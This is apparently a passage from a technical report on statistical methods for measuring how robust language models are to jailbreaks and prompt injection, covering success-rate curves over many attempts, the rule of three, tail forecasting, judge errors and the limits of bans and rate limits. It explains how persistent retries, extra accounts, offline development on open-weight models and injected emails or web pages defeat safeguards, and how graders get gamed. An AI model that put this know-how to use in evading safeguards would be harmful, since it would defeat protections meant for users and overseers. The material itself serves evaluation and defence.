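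An attacker's requests may also differ from the tester's. When Feng and colleagues fitted the model to random subsets of the 159 requests, the average error rose only from 1.7 points with all of them to 2.1 with 80 and 2.9 with 40. But random subsets resemble the full set, so this result doesn't show how accurate the forecast would be for a different kind of request. Suppose 5% of an attacker's requests have a one-in-a-million chance of success on each attempt, and the rest come from the Beta(0.4, 4) pool that the tester used. After 10,000 attempts on each request, about 9% will be unbroken, compared with the tester's forecast of about 4%.

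A forecast for one attack doesn't apply to a different one either, since injected text changed the shape of the curve in the experiments by Halder and colleagues. All the methods here also assume that attempts on the same request are independent and equally likely to succeed. An attack that adapts after failed attempts breaks this assumption. For such an attack, a tester could count whole runs instead of attempts, with several fresh runs on each request, and forecast the success rate for a larger number of runs. This wouldn't predict the effect of longer runs.

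The judge's errors also accumulate as the budget grows. A judge that wrongly accepts one response in 1,000 will have marked 63% of unbreakable requests as broken after 1,000 attempts on each, and a forecast based on its verdicts will include those errors.

Testers can check for some of these problems before relying on a forecast. With 100 attempts per request, they can fit the forecasting model to ten of them, forecast the success rate at 100 and compare it with the measured rate. If the exponent changes when they refit to all 100, extrapolating further is risky. They can also fit a lognormal distribution alongside the Beta. A wide gap between the two forecasts means the result depends mostly on the assumed distribution. Neither check can detect a bend that begins beyond the tested range. Detecting one requires long searches on at least a random sample of the requests.

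*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* instead measures small probabilities directly, using importance sampling. It creates unsafe versions of the target model that produce harmful responses more often, samples from them, and weights each response by how likely the original model is to produce it relative to the unsafe version. If an unsafe version gives a harmful response once in 50 tries, and the original is 20,000 times less likely to give each such response, the original's probability of giving a harmful response is one in a million. A thousand samples from the unsafe version would contain about 20 harmful responses, while the original would need about a million attempts to produce one.

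The correction requires the probability of each response under both models, and someone has to build the unsafe version, so the method suits developers better than outside testers. It also estimates the risk for one prompt at a time, so a tester who wants to predict the success of an attack that keeps generating new prompts would still have to average over the prompts the attacker might send.

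## What can be concluded when few or no attacks succeed

SABER and similar forecasts only work if some attacks in the test succeeded. If every attempt failed, the best-fitting success probability is zero, so the forecast is zero at any budget. A test with no successes still limits how high the success rate can be, but that limit depends heavily on how the tester spread the attempts across requests.

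### The rule of three

Suppose $n$ independent attempts all fail, and each had the same unknown chance $p$ of success. The probability of this result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value at which that probability has dropped to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With any larger $p$, more than 95% of such tests would have produced at least one success. (This doesn't mean that $p$ has a 95% chance of being below the limit. That chance also depends on how plausible a low $p$ was before the test.)

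The rule is common in medicine, where a small trial often finds no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that such a trial doesn't show that a drug is harmless, and advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. In an attack test, thoroughness depends on the judge that decides whether each attack succeeded. If the judge recognises only half of the real successes, the upper limit doubles from $3/n$ to $6/n$.

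The formula also works for other confidence levels, an advantage that *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* points out. Replacing 0.05 with 0.01 gives a 99% limit of about $4.6/n$. Published limits can also differ because some come from two-sided intervals. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which tests models on school mathematics, reports zero failures in a million as a rate between 0 and 5.3 in a million, which matches a two-sided 99% interval.

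If a few attempts succeed, the upper limit is the value of $p$ at which the chance of seeing that many successes or fewer is 5%. For large $n$, it is about $4.7/n$ after one success, $6.3/n$ after two and $10.5/n$ after five. Anthropic's five successes in 7,124 trials against Claude Fable 5.1 would give a limit of about 0.15% if the trials were independent. The trials probably weren't independent, because the benchmark made repeated attempts.

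A test with no failures is much stronger evidence against common failures than against rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares a risky model with one that fails half as often. If their failure rates are 1% and 0.5%, 520 prompts without a failure shift the odds about 14-fold towards the safer model. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3. Getting the upper limit on the failure rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 independent prompts without a failure, which is more prompts than any of the eight test suites Kaur examined contains.

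### Repeated attempts on the same requests

Suppose a tester draws 100 requests at random, tries each one 100 times and sees no success. With $n = 10{,}000$, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.03% on the average success rate per attempt. But if every attempt succeeded on 3% of all requests, a random sample of 100 requests would miss all of those about 5% of the time. The average success rate could therefore be about 3%, a hundred times the limit given by the rule of three.

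The true limit depends on how easy the weak requests are to break. Let a share $f$ of all requests have success probability $\theta$ per attempt, and let the rest be unbreakable. The chance of a clean test is then

$$\left[1-f\left(1-(1-\theta)^{100}\right)\right]^{100}.$$

The table shows the largest $f$ for which this chance is still 5%.

| Success chance on weak requests | Largest share of weak requests | Average success rate per attempt |
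|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.0% | 0.30% |
| 1% | 4.7% | 0.047% |
| 0.1% | 31% | 0.031% |
| 0.03% | 100% | 0.030% |

Ten thousand failed attempts, each on a different request, would put an upper limit of 0.03% on the average success rate however much the requests differ, because each attempt would be a fresh draw from the whole population. ASR@100 can't exceed 100 times the average rate per attempt, so its upper limit would be about 3%, the same as in the repeated test. A tester with enough requests can therefore try each one only once and still get upper limits that are almost as low.

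Neither test rules out high success rates for an attacker who makes more attempts per request. If every request had a 0.03% chance of breaking per attempt, both tests would find no successful attacks 5% of the time. But an attacker would break 26% of requests within 1,000 attempts each and 95% within 10,000.

Statisticians often describe clustering by a correlation $\rho$. It is 0 if attempts on the same request are no more alike than attempts on different requests, and 1 if they always have the same outcome. With $m$ attempts per request, $n$ attempts are worth roughly

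$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. If $\rho = 0.1$, the 10,000 attempts are worth about 917, and the rule of three gives a limit of 0.33%. Kaur warns that this is an approximation and recommends modelling the variation between requests directly, for example with the beta-binomial distribution. With the same $\rho$, that distribution gives a limit of 0.13%.

A test with no successes gives no information about $\rho$, however, so the tester has to take a value from other tests or accept the worst-case limit, which is three divided by the number of requests. Even that limit may be too low if many requests come from the same template. If 100 requests come in families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, they are equivalent to only about 29 independent ones, and the limit rises from 3% to about 10%.

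Published reports don't always make the unit of counting clear. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, a 2023 model. Four of 328 prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% per prompt. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card doesn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate per response, which is what matters to users.

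### Forecasting the most dangerous prompt

A prompt that has failed many times may still have a small chance of working. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* describes a test of 313 harmful requests from a public set called StrongREJECT, with no jailbreak added. When each model gave one response, always choosing the most likely next word, Phi-4 answered 1.0% of the requests harmfully and Llama 3.1 8B 1.6%. After 10,000 randomly sampled responses per request, the shares with at least one harmful response were 27.1% and 74.0%. (Some of the increase may be judge error.)

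Jones and colleagues use these small probabilities to forecast how dangerous the worst prompt in a much larger set will be. They begin by estimating each test prompt's elicitation probability $p_i$, the chance that one response to it shows the unwanted behavior. They then convert it to a score,

$$\psi_i = -\ln(-\ln p_i),$$

which is about −2.6 for a probability of one in a million, −1.5 for one in a hundred and 0.4 for one half.

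The next step relies on extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in big samples. For many distributions, the far tail takes one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel, in which the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above $\psi$ is a straight line:

$$\ln P(\psi_i > \psi) \approx a\psi + b, \qquad a<0.$$

They fit this line to the ten highest scores. Setting the share to $1/n$ gives the score they expect for the worst of $n$ prompts, $\psi(n) = -(\ln n + b)/a$. This means $-\ln p$ for the worst prompt falls as a power of $n$.

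For example, suppose the line gives a probability of $10^{-6}$ for the worst of 100 prompts and $10^{-4}$ for the worst of 1,000. The exponent goes from −6 to −4, and each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts also multiplies it by two thirds. The line therefore forecasts a probability of about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000, even though the tester might not yet have seen a single harmful response.

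Jones and colleagues support the choice of the Gumbel shape mainly by analogy with the scaling laws of model training, so the case for it depends on how well the forecasts work. They tested it on two Claude models from 2024 and the base models behind them, using prompts about 19 dangerous substances. From 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. For comparison, they also fitted a lognormal distribution to all the test prompts. (They apply it to $-\ln p$, whereas Biroli's lognormal describes the probabilities themselves.)

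The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude for this forecast and two related ones.

| Forecast | Line through ten highest scores | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful response in the whole set | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, and 2.4 is a factor of about 250. The fitted line underestimated the worst prompt 34% of the time, and the lognormal did so 72% of the time. An underestimate makes the model look safer than it is. Using 1,000 test prompts instead of 100 reduced the line's error by about 0.7 orders of magnitude but barely reduced the lognormal's.

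The line's forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the truth 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error of 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. A fit to ten points depends heavily on which prompts happen to be in the test, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge.

The forecasts reach at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work for deployments with billions of prompts, but checking this would have taken too much computation. To save computation, most of their experiments also measured the probability of one fixed answer or keyword, while a real attacker would accept any useful answer.

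A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku measured probabilities by sampling responses and counting those that contained the key information. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. However, with 100 responses per prompt, the smallest measurable nonzero probability was 1%, so large errors were hardly possible.

*Estimating Tail Risks* estimates the probability of any harmful response instead of a fixed answer. It found that ordinary rewording can change this probability by many orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate rose from about $5\times10^{-12}$ to 0.15% with the most harmful of 25 rewordings. The researchers then used 30% of the reworded prompts to accurately predict the worst-case risk for the other 70%. But both groups were drawn at random from rewordings of the same 309 requests, so this provides little evidence of how well the method would work on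 new requests.

### A lower limit on the time to the first unsafe output

Instead of forecasting the worst prompt, Davidov and colleagues calculate a separate limit for each new prompt. For a prompt $X$, the method gives a number $L(X)$ such that

$$P\big(T \ge L(X)\big) \ge 90\%,$$

where $T$ is the time-to-success, with an unsafe response counting as a success. The 90% refers to new prompts drawn from the same source as the test prompts, and the user can choose a different level. There is also a small chance, which the user sets, that the guarantee fails because the test data were unrepresentative.

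First, the researchers train a model to predict from a prompt's text how soon an unsafe response will come. For any level $\tau$, the model estimates the number $q_\tau(X)$ that $T$ falls below with probability $\tau$. If the model were perfect, $\tau = 10\%$ would give the right limit. Because it makes mistakes, the researchers check it on a second set of prompts and choose the highest level at which no more than an estimated 10% of those prompts produce an unsafe response before the limit $q_\tau(X)$.

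This check needs many responses, because the tester can find out whether $q_\tau(X)$ was too high for a prompt only if they are prepared to sample that many responses. Davidov and colleagues therefore either sample up to a predicted number of responses $f_i$ for a prompt or don't sample it at all. They take $f_i$ from a somewhat higher level, such as 20%, and cap it. A lower limit might not let them tell whether $q_\tau(X)$ was too high, and a higher one would add no useful information. A sampled prompt that had a one-in-four chance of selection counts four times, to make up for similar prompts left out.

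Large weights make the result noisy, so the researchers choose the selection probabilities $\pi_i$ that minimise the average of $1/\pi_i$ within a total budget of $B$ responses:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{1}{\pi_i} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{K} f_i\pi_i \le B .$$

The solution is $\pi_i = \min(1,\, c/\sqrt{f_i})$, where the budget determines $c$. If both probabilities are below 1, a prompt that needs up to 400 responses is half as likely to be selected as one that needs up to 100.

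The theorem guarantees somewhat less than 90% coverage, and the shortfall grows with the largest weight. With 20,000 prompts in the second set and a 5% chance of failure, the guaranteed coverage is about 87% if no weight exceeds 1, but about 72% if the largest weight is 10.

Measured coverage was closer to the target. Davidov and colleagues took 99,442 sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset for testing toxic language, and had the small model Llama 3.2 1B write the second half of each. They generated about 30 million responses and used a classifier to label the toxic ones. The optimised method stayed close to 90% coverage at every budget, with little variation between runs, and its limits rose as the budget grew. The uncalibrated predictions were too conservative. A simpler method, which set the number of responses at random regardless of the prompt, gave invalid limits at small budgets.

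The 90% guarantee is an average over all prompts, so it may not hold for the dangerous ones. If 5% of prompts are dangerous, the limits could be wrong for every one of them and the method would still meet its target. A developer also can't pick out the prompts with the highest limits and assume that 90% of those limits hold. The method can't give a limit above the cap on responses, so it doesn't need to assume a tail shape, but it also doesn't predict what happens in very long searches.

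### Guaranteed bounds for a single prompt

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) considers the chance that one fixed prompt produces a harmful response. Ordinary sampling gives an upper limit on this chance, but the lower limit is zero if no sampled response is harmful. The paper gives a way to calculate a lower limit above zero that holds with certainty.

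A model builds a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so all possible responses form a tree. The probability of reaching any point in the tree is the product of the token probabilities along the path to it. The researchers explore part of this tree, using the model's internal activations to decide which branches to try first. When a partial response is already harmful, they add its probability to a running total and stop exploring that branch. Unexplored branches can only add to this total, so it can't exceed the true probability of harm, even if the search chooses its branches badly.

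The experiments tested the method on four prompts with small open models, generating about 1,000 tokens in each setting. Ordinary sampling found no harmful responses, which gave 95% upper limits of 3.8% to 28% on the probability of one. The tree search found harmful branches in 38 of 40 settings, which gave lower limits on that probability from about $4\times10^{-34}$ to $1.3\times10^{-6}$. Even in the setting where the two limits were closest, the upper limit was about 75,000 times the lower one.

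A positive lower limit on the probability of a harmful response proves that such a response is possible, but no lower limit can show that a model is safe. The same tree could in principle also provide a guaranteed upper limit. For example, if a few harmless refusals together had a probability of 99%, the probability of harm would be at most 1%. This would work only for prompts to which the model nearly always gives one of a few responses.

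The proof also assumes that a harmful response stays harmful whatever text follows. In three of the four experiments, the judge only checked for certain words, so it could count a harmless mention as harm. The guarantee doesn't cover such errors because it takes the judge's definition of harm as given.

### What each method assumes

| Method | Result | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of three | Upper limit on the average success rate | Attempts are independent and come from the same population as the attacker's |
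| Line through the highest scores | Forecast for the worst of many prompts | Test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, which has a Gumbel tail |
| Calibrated limit | Lower limit on the time to the first unsafe output | Prompts are independent and come from the same distribution; the tester fixes the number of responses in advance |
| Tree search | Lower limit on harm from one prompt | The tester knows the token probabilities; later text can't undo harm |

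The first three methods all depend on where the prompts come from. Kaur notes that a test with no failures places no limit on the failure rate for a different set of prompts, unless something links the two sets. The prompts that cause harm might be almost absent from the test but make up most of what an attacker sends.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) define a distribution of artificial prompts that anyone can reproduce. To measure rare behavior, they repeatedly keep the worst prompts and generate more like them. If they keep the worst tenth in each of three rounds and 30% of the final set reaches the target, the estimated probability is $0.1^3 \times 0.3$, or 0.03%. They measured excessively long and repetitive responses in 12 models, and the estimates varied substantially with both the prompt distribution and the model.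 They say the results are useful for comparing models but don't estimate how often the behavior occurs in real use.

An adaptive attacker's attempts aren't independent and don't come from a fixed distribution, so the rule of three isn't valid for individual attempts. The forecasts of Jones and colleagues aren't valid here either, because they cover only attackers who don't adapt. A new method of attack can also change the shape of the tail.

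The lower limits on time-to-success from Davidov and colleagues can hold for some adaptive attacks, because they allow any dependence between the responses to one prompt. A tester could run one adaptive attack on many requests and calculate such a limit for it. The limit would hold for the same attack on new requests from the same source, but not for an attacker who changed the method or chose requests for which the limit was wrong. The tree bound holds whatever the attacker does, but it applies to only one prompt, and the attacker can write another.

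The rule of three can still work if the tester counts each whole attack campaign as one trial. Kaur counts a hundred prompts from one expert, each based on the previous response, as a single trial. If ten independent campaigns all fail, the upper limit on the chance that such a campaign succeeds is 26%.

The strength of the evidence from a failed campaign depends on how well the campaign distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones. In Kaur's illustration, if a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, a failure multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by nine. If it succeeds against 85% of acceptable models instead, a failure multiplies those odds by only 1.5. Measuring the success rate against unsafe models requires a model known to be unsafe. Kaur writes that AI companies routinely build such models but almost never report how often their attacks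 succeed against them.

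## How the usual robustness figures misstate risk

After testing a model, developers usually publish a few numbers, such as a success rate, an average attack cost or the hours that experts spent attacking it. Each number leaves out part of the distribution of attack costs, which can make the model look safer or weaker than it is.

### Success at one small budget

A single-attempt success rate accurately measures the risk from many casual users who each try once. If 100,000 people each make one attempt on a random request from the Beta(0.4, 4) pool, about 9,100 will succeed, however heavy the tail is. The same rate is far too low for anyone who keeps trying, because 74% of the requests succeed within 100 attempts.

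VentureBeat reported from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, that prompt injections succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. In these tests, the model was operating a computer's graphical interface without extra safeguards. Treating each attempt as an independent 17.8% chance overestimates the risk from repeated attempts, as the same method did for Opus 4.5, because it predicts a 99% success rate after 24 attempts.

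A single-attempt rate also overstates how much a defence helps. VentureBeat reports that in a coding test of the later Claude Opus 4.8, safeguards cut the success rate of single attempts from 7.03% to 2.09%, a factor of 3.4. Dividing every success probability in the Beta(0.4, 4) pool by 3.4 would lower the success rate from 9.1% to 2.7% at one attempt, but only from 80% to about 68% at 200 attempts, because the attacker can make up for most of the reduction by trying more often.

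Even a figure for many attempts applies only to the setting tested. In a coding environment, the attack on Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts. Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which people emailed an assistant running on the same model and tried to make it reveal a secret. Nobody succeeded in 6,000 attempts. But the assistant was told never to reveal credentials or run commands in response to an email, and every attempt sought the same secret, so the challenge tested only one request against one defence.

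Newer models have much lower rates. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5 on a Gray Swan benchmark, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. These figures support ranking the two models at 15 attempts, but they are little help in estimating the rate at 1,000 attempts. For Opus 5, that rate could be anywhere from 2% to 74% if the attempts on each scenario are independent. It would be 2% if a few scenarios were weak and the rest unbreakable, and 74% if all were equally hard.

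Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. By the rule of three, the same attackers could still succeed in up to 2.3% of similar scenarios with the same effort.

A refusal rate also doesn't show how many attempts an attacker needs. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every jailbreak had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who tried 20 would succeed 83% of the time. The same refusal rate could also result if a few jailbreaks always worked and the others never did, and then an attacker who knew a working one would need only one attempt.

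Some figures cover only one known attack. In July 2026, a new filter for Claude Fable 5 blocked, "in over 99% of cases", the jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). This is evidence that the filter works against the technique as people had used it. If each use still had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker could also look for a different technique.

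### Average attempts and average cost

Testers sometimes report the average number of attempts among the searches that succeeded. With a cap of $L$ attempts per search, this average is

$$E[T \mid T\le L] = \frac{E[\min(T,L)] - L\,S(L)}{1-S(L)}.$$

To get the mean number of attempts per successful search, subtract the failed searches' contribution from the mean over all searches, then divide by the fraction that succeed. In the Beta(0.4, 4) pool with a cap of 100 attempts, this gives $39.8 - 26.4 = 13.4$, divided by 0.736, or about 18.

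| Cap on attempts | Requests broken | Average among successes | Average over all searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 74% | 18 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 89% | 74 | 172 |
| 10,000 | 96% | 290 | 702 |

The model and the attack are the same in every row. The average among successes leaves out the hardest requests, so it understates the mean number of attempts needed to break a request, which is infinite in this pool. The average also rises with the cap, so a model can appear to have become more robust when the tester has only allowed more attempts.

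The average number of attempts among successful attacks can even rank models in the wrong order. Suppose one model complies at the first attempt on 5% of requests and never on the others, so its average is 1. A second model has a 1% chance of complying at each attempt on any request, and with a cap of 100 attempts per request its average is 42. The second model looks much stronger by this measure, yet the attacker succeeds on 63% of requests against it and only 5% against the first.

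Including the failed searches creates the opposite problem, because a few expensive requests raise the average far above what many others cost. At ten cents an attempt, requests in the bottom row cost $70 on average, but half break for less than $2, and 9% break at the first attempt. In a more extreme pool, 90% of requests could break at the first attempt and the rest after 100,000, for an average of about 10,000 attempts.

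The average over all searches correctly gives the total effort for an attacker who tries every request on the list and gives up on each one at the cap. An attacker who can choose among the requests will need much less effort.

### Expert hours without a break

Other robustness claims rest on how much human effort has failed to break a model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested filters that Anthropic had trained to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants in a bounty programme could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions. The paper reports that none of them found one in more than 3,000 hours.

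The researchers estimated those hours by dividing the usage logs into fixed-length time slots and counting each slot in which a participant had used the system. They calibrated the totals against a survey that asked participants how long they had worked and paid $50 for each reply. Their estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, so the headline figure is conservative. The researchers warn that relying on self-reports may still have made the estimate too high.

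About 183 people actively took part, for an average of 26 hours each. If every hour of anyone's work had the same chance of success, that chance would be below about one in 1,570 by the rule of three. But people differ in skill, and their chances may change as they learn. If everyone had worked for 26 hours and a jailbreak took at least 50 hours of learning, the programme would have found none, however many people took part.

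Counting people instead of hours gives a limit that doesn't assume a constant chance of success per hour. With 183 people having failed, up to 1.6% of similar people might succeed with similar effort, or about 160 in a group of 10,000. Neither limit covers someone who works on the problem for a year.

The definition of success matters as much as the hours. To count as a universal jailbreak, a report had to answer all ten questions with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. None of the 113 reports did, but nine answered more than six questions at that level. More than 30 answered the easiest question, and only four answered the hardest. The programme therefore supports the claim that the model resists any single method meant to work on every question, but only a much weaker claim about its resistance on any one question.

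It also tested a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. A later version with different filters added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, but the evidence for its robustness comes from automated tests.

A report that testers found no serious jailbreak is even weaker evidence of robustness if it doesn't measure their effort. Anthropic writes that it has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1. How much that means depends on how long the testers searched and what they would have counted as critical.

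### Time to the first jailbreak

When experts succeed, testers can report how long it took. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. For requests about biological misuse, its experts needed ten minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. The institute describes this as a 40-fold difference in effort.

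Each of these times is a single draw from a distribution. If two models are equally robust and the hazard is constant, the chance that one time is at least $r$ times the other is $2/(1+r)$, which is about 5% for $r=40$. If the times instead follow the power law from the earlier comparison, with $\alpha = 1$, the chance rises to about 14%. The average time is also uncertain after a single seven-hour search. Even with a constant hazard, its 95% interval runs from about 2 hours to about 280.

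The experts' methods are better evidence than how long they took. They broke the first model with a vulnerability that was already public, but needed a new jailbreak for the second. This suggests that the second developer had dealt with the known attacks, though it doesn't show that finding another new jailbreak will also take seven hours.

The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than an expert to develop a similar attack. The expert's time therefore underestimates how long a novice working alone would take, although a novice who can copy a published jailbreak would need less time than the expert.

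A reported jailbreak time can also apply only to a model's best-defended area. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the institute says that jailbreaking one model took about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. The institute found uneven coverage even within a category, and some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. Someone who heard only the five-hour figure would greatly overestimate how long most attacks on that model take.

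Finding a jailbreak proves that one exists, whatever the distribution of search times. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute's experts found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks with several turns. Failed attacks in other tests would not change that result, though a developer can fix the weakness afterwards.

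The time to the first break after a public release also depends on how many people are trying, since many independent searches shorten the wait. A quick break therefore doesn't mean that a lone attacker would have succeeded easily.

People may disagree about whether the search for a jailbreak has ended. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have broken Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch in June 2026, and that Anthropic denied this was a real jailbreak. The time to the first jailbreak was very short by the hacker's definition, but by Anthropic's that search was still unfinished.

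### False successes

Judge errors usually make a model look weaker as the attack budget grows. If a judge wrongly counts 0.1% of failed attempts as successes, as in the earlier example, the chance of at least one false success on an unbreakable request rises from 9.5% in 100 attempts to 63% in 1,000 and almost 100% in 10,000.

A judge like this also changes the apparent shape of the tail. To survive an attempt, a request now has to avoid both a real success and a false one, so the measured survival function is

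$$S_{\text{measured}}(N) = 0.999^N\, S(N).$$

For the Beta(0.4, 4) pool, this is exactly the same curve as in the earlier version, where every request had at least a 0.1% chance of breaking. The tester would conclude that an attacker can break 99% of the requests within about 2,070 attempts, when the true number is about 370,000. An exponential ending to a measured curve may therefore come from the judge rather than the model.

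To keep false successes below 5% at 1,000 attempts, the judge could wrongly accept only about five responses in 100,000. By the rule of three, confirming that rate would require the judge to assess some 60,000 harmless responses without a mistake. It takes much less work to have people check the successes the judge reports, and to continue the search after each false one. At a 0.1% error rate, 1,000 attempts on each of 159 unbreakable requests would produce only about 159 responses to check.

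Measuring a judge's error rate on ordinary refusals may not be enough, because an attacker can also search for the judge's mistakes. In the experiment by Sharma and colleagues, the most successful participants mainly exploited the grading. Some reworded harmful questions until they were nearly benign, and others got very long answers that scored points through their length. The researchers believe that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than those of a model without safeguards.

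### Successes that don't repeat

A real success may still be hard to reproduce. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) describe a jailbreak prompt that worked in only 5 of 10 repeats, although the attack that produced it had a reported success rate of 80%. They conclude that published success rates are inflated.

An attack success rate is the share of requests for which an attack worked at least once, while the repeat rate of 5 in 10 is the chance that one finished prompt works again. An attacker who can resend a prompt that works half the time will succeed within ten tries 99.9% of the time. The low repeat rate matters much more to an attacker who needs ten successes in a row, which would happen about once in 1,000 attempts.

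Low repeat rates are expected when a search stops at its first success. Suppose an attacker sends the same prompt repeatedly for each request, and the success probabilities follow a Beta(0.4, 4) distribution across requests. If the first attempt succeeds, later attempts at the same request will succeed 26% of the time on average, compared with 1.3% if the first success comes at attempt 100.

In their main experiments, Monteuuis and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the judge rated the response harmful every time. Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points. PAIR's rate, for example, fell from 96% to 80%. When the researchers removed the judge's randomness, one verdict and ten gave identical rates, so that randomness caused the whole drop.

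This shows that a single verdict is unreliable, but not that it overstates attack success by 12 to 24 points. If a judge recognises a harmful response 95% of the time, ten verdicts will all be correct only 60% of the time. The stricter rule therefore rejects many real successes along with the false ones, and a majority vote would be fairer. The evaluation also used only ten prompts, and all the targets were open models.

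Turning off a target model's randomness doesn't always make results repeatable. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Claude models, using the setting that is supposed to remove randomness. Claude Haiku 4.5's answers matched exactly 98.5% of the time, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's matched only 58.5% of the time.

### Rate limits, bans and monitoring

A developer could reply that success rates at 1,000 or 10,000 attempts don't matter because real attackers never make that many. The UK AI Security Institute lists detecting and banning malicious users among the safeguards companies use. OpenAI says it also looks for abuse after conversations have ended and is stricter with accounts it considers risky. If such measures stop attackers early, the success rate after a few attempts might describe the actual danger better than a long test on an account that nobody will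 ban.

How far this reply holds depends on how quickly a ban comes. Suppose each failed attempt leads to a ban with probability $d$. An attacker with one account then breaks a request with success probability $\theta$ before the ban with probability

$$\frac{\theta}{\theta + d(1-\theta)}.$$

In the Beta(0.4, 4) pool, the attacker breaks 34% of requests if the ban comes after an average of ten failures, 65% if it comes after 100, and 85% if it comes after 1,000. Quick bans therefore protect many of the harder requests but do little to protect the easy ones. Even with a ban after an average of ten failures, the attacker breaks almost four times as many requests as the 9% broken with a single attempt.

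Bans protect less when the attacker has more accounts. With ten accounts that each last ten failures on average, the attacker breaks about 73% of requests, nearly as many as with 100 attempts and no bans. The price of a new account is then part of the attack cost. A rate limit without a ban only adds time, so at 100 attempts a day, 1,000 attempts take ten days.

Stricter treatment of suspicious users can also change the tail of the distribution. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, the company trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. If failed attacks raise the chance of being flagged, each failure makes the next attempt less likely to succeed, and a test on an unflagged account overstates what a persistent attacker can do. But an attacker who opens a new account regains the original chance of success, so restarting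 is worthwhile even if the attempts would otherwise be independent.

The reply fails for models whose weights anyone can download. As the institute points out, users can disable the monitoring and cheaply remove the trained refusals, and the developer can't fix a jailbreak on copies it doesn't host. An attacker may also use such a model to develop an attack and send only the finished prompt to the monitored one. The monitored service would then receive far fewer attempts than the search took.

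Bans also work poorly against prompt injection, because the attacker doesn't need an account. The attacker can put the instruction in an email or on a web page that someone else's assistant reads, and can spread thousands of attempts over as many victims. In the email challenge that Willison describes, the flood of messages triggered the suspension of the Google account used by the assistant under attack.

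## What a robustness report should contain

Readers of a robustness report worry about different attackers. A company that runs a chatbot may expect thousands of users who each try a few prompts, while a government may worry about one group that keeps trying for months. Each reader needs to look up how often their attacker would succeed and what the attack would cost, so the tester has to publish the whole success curve and explain how the test produced it.

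### What to record

The core of the report is ASR@N over the full range of budgets tested, with an interval at each point. Some developers already publish part of this. According to VentureBeat, the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 separates prompt-injection results by environment, number of attempts and safeguards. In the graphical-interface test described earlier, safeguards lowered the attack success rate at 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

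Confidence intervals should depend on the number of separate tasks. Talokar and colleagues tested 176 prompts, four versions of each of 44 tasks. The standard formula they used for the intervals around their success curves assumes independent observations, so the intervals are probably too narrow. If all four versions of a task always had the same outcome, the correct intervals would be about twice as wide. A tester can account for the dependence between versions by resampling whole tasks.

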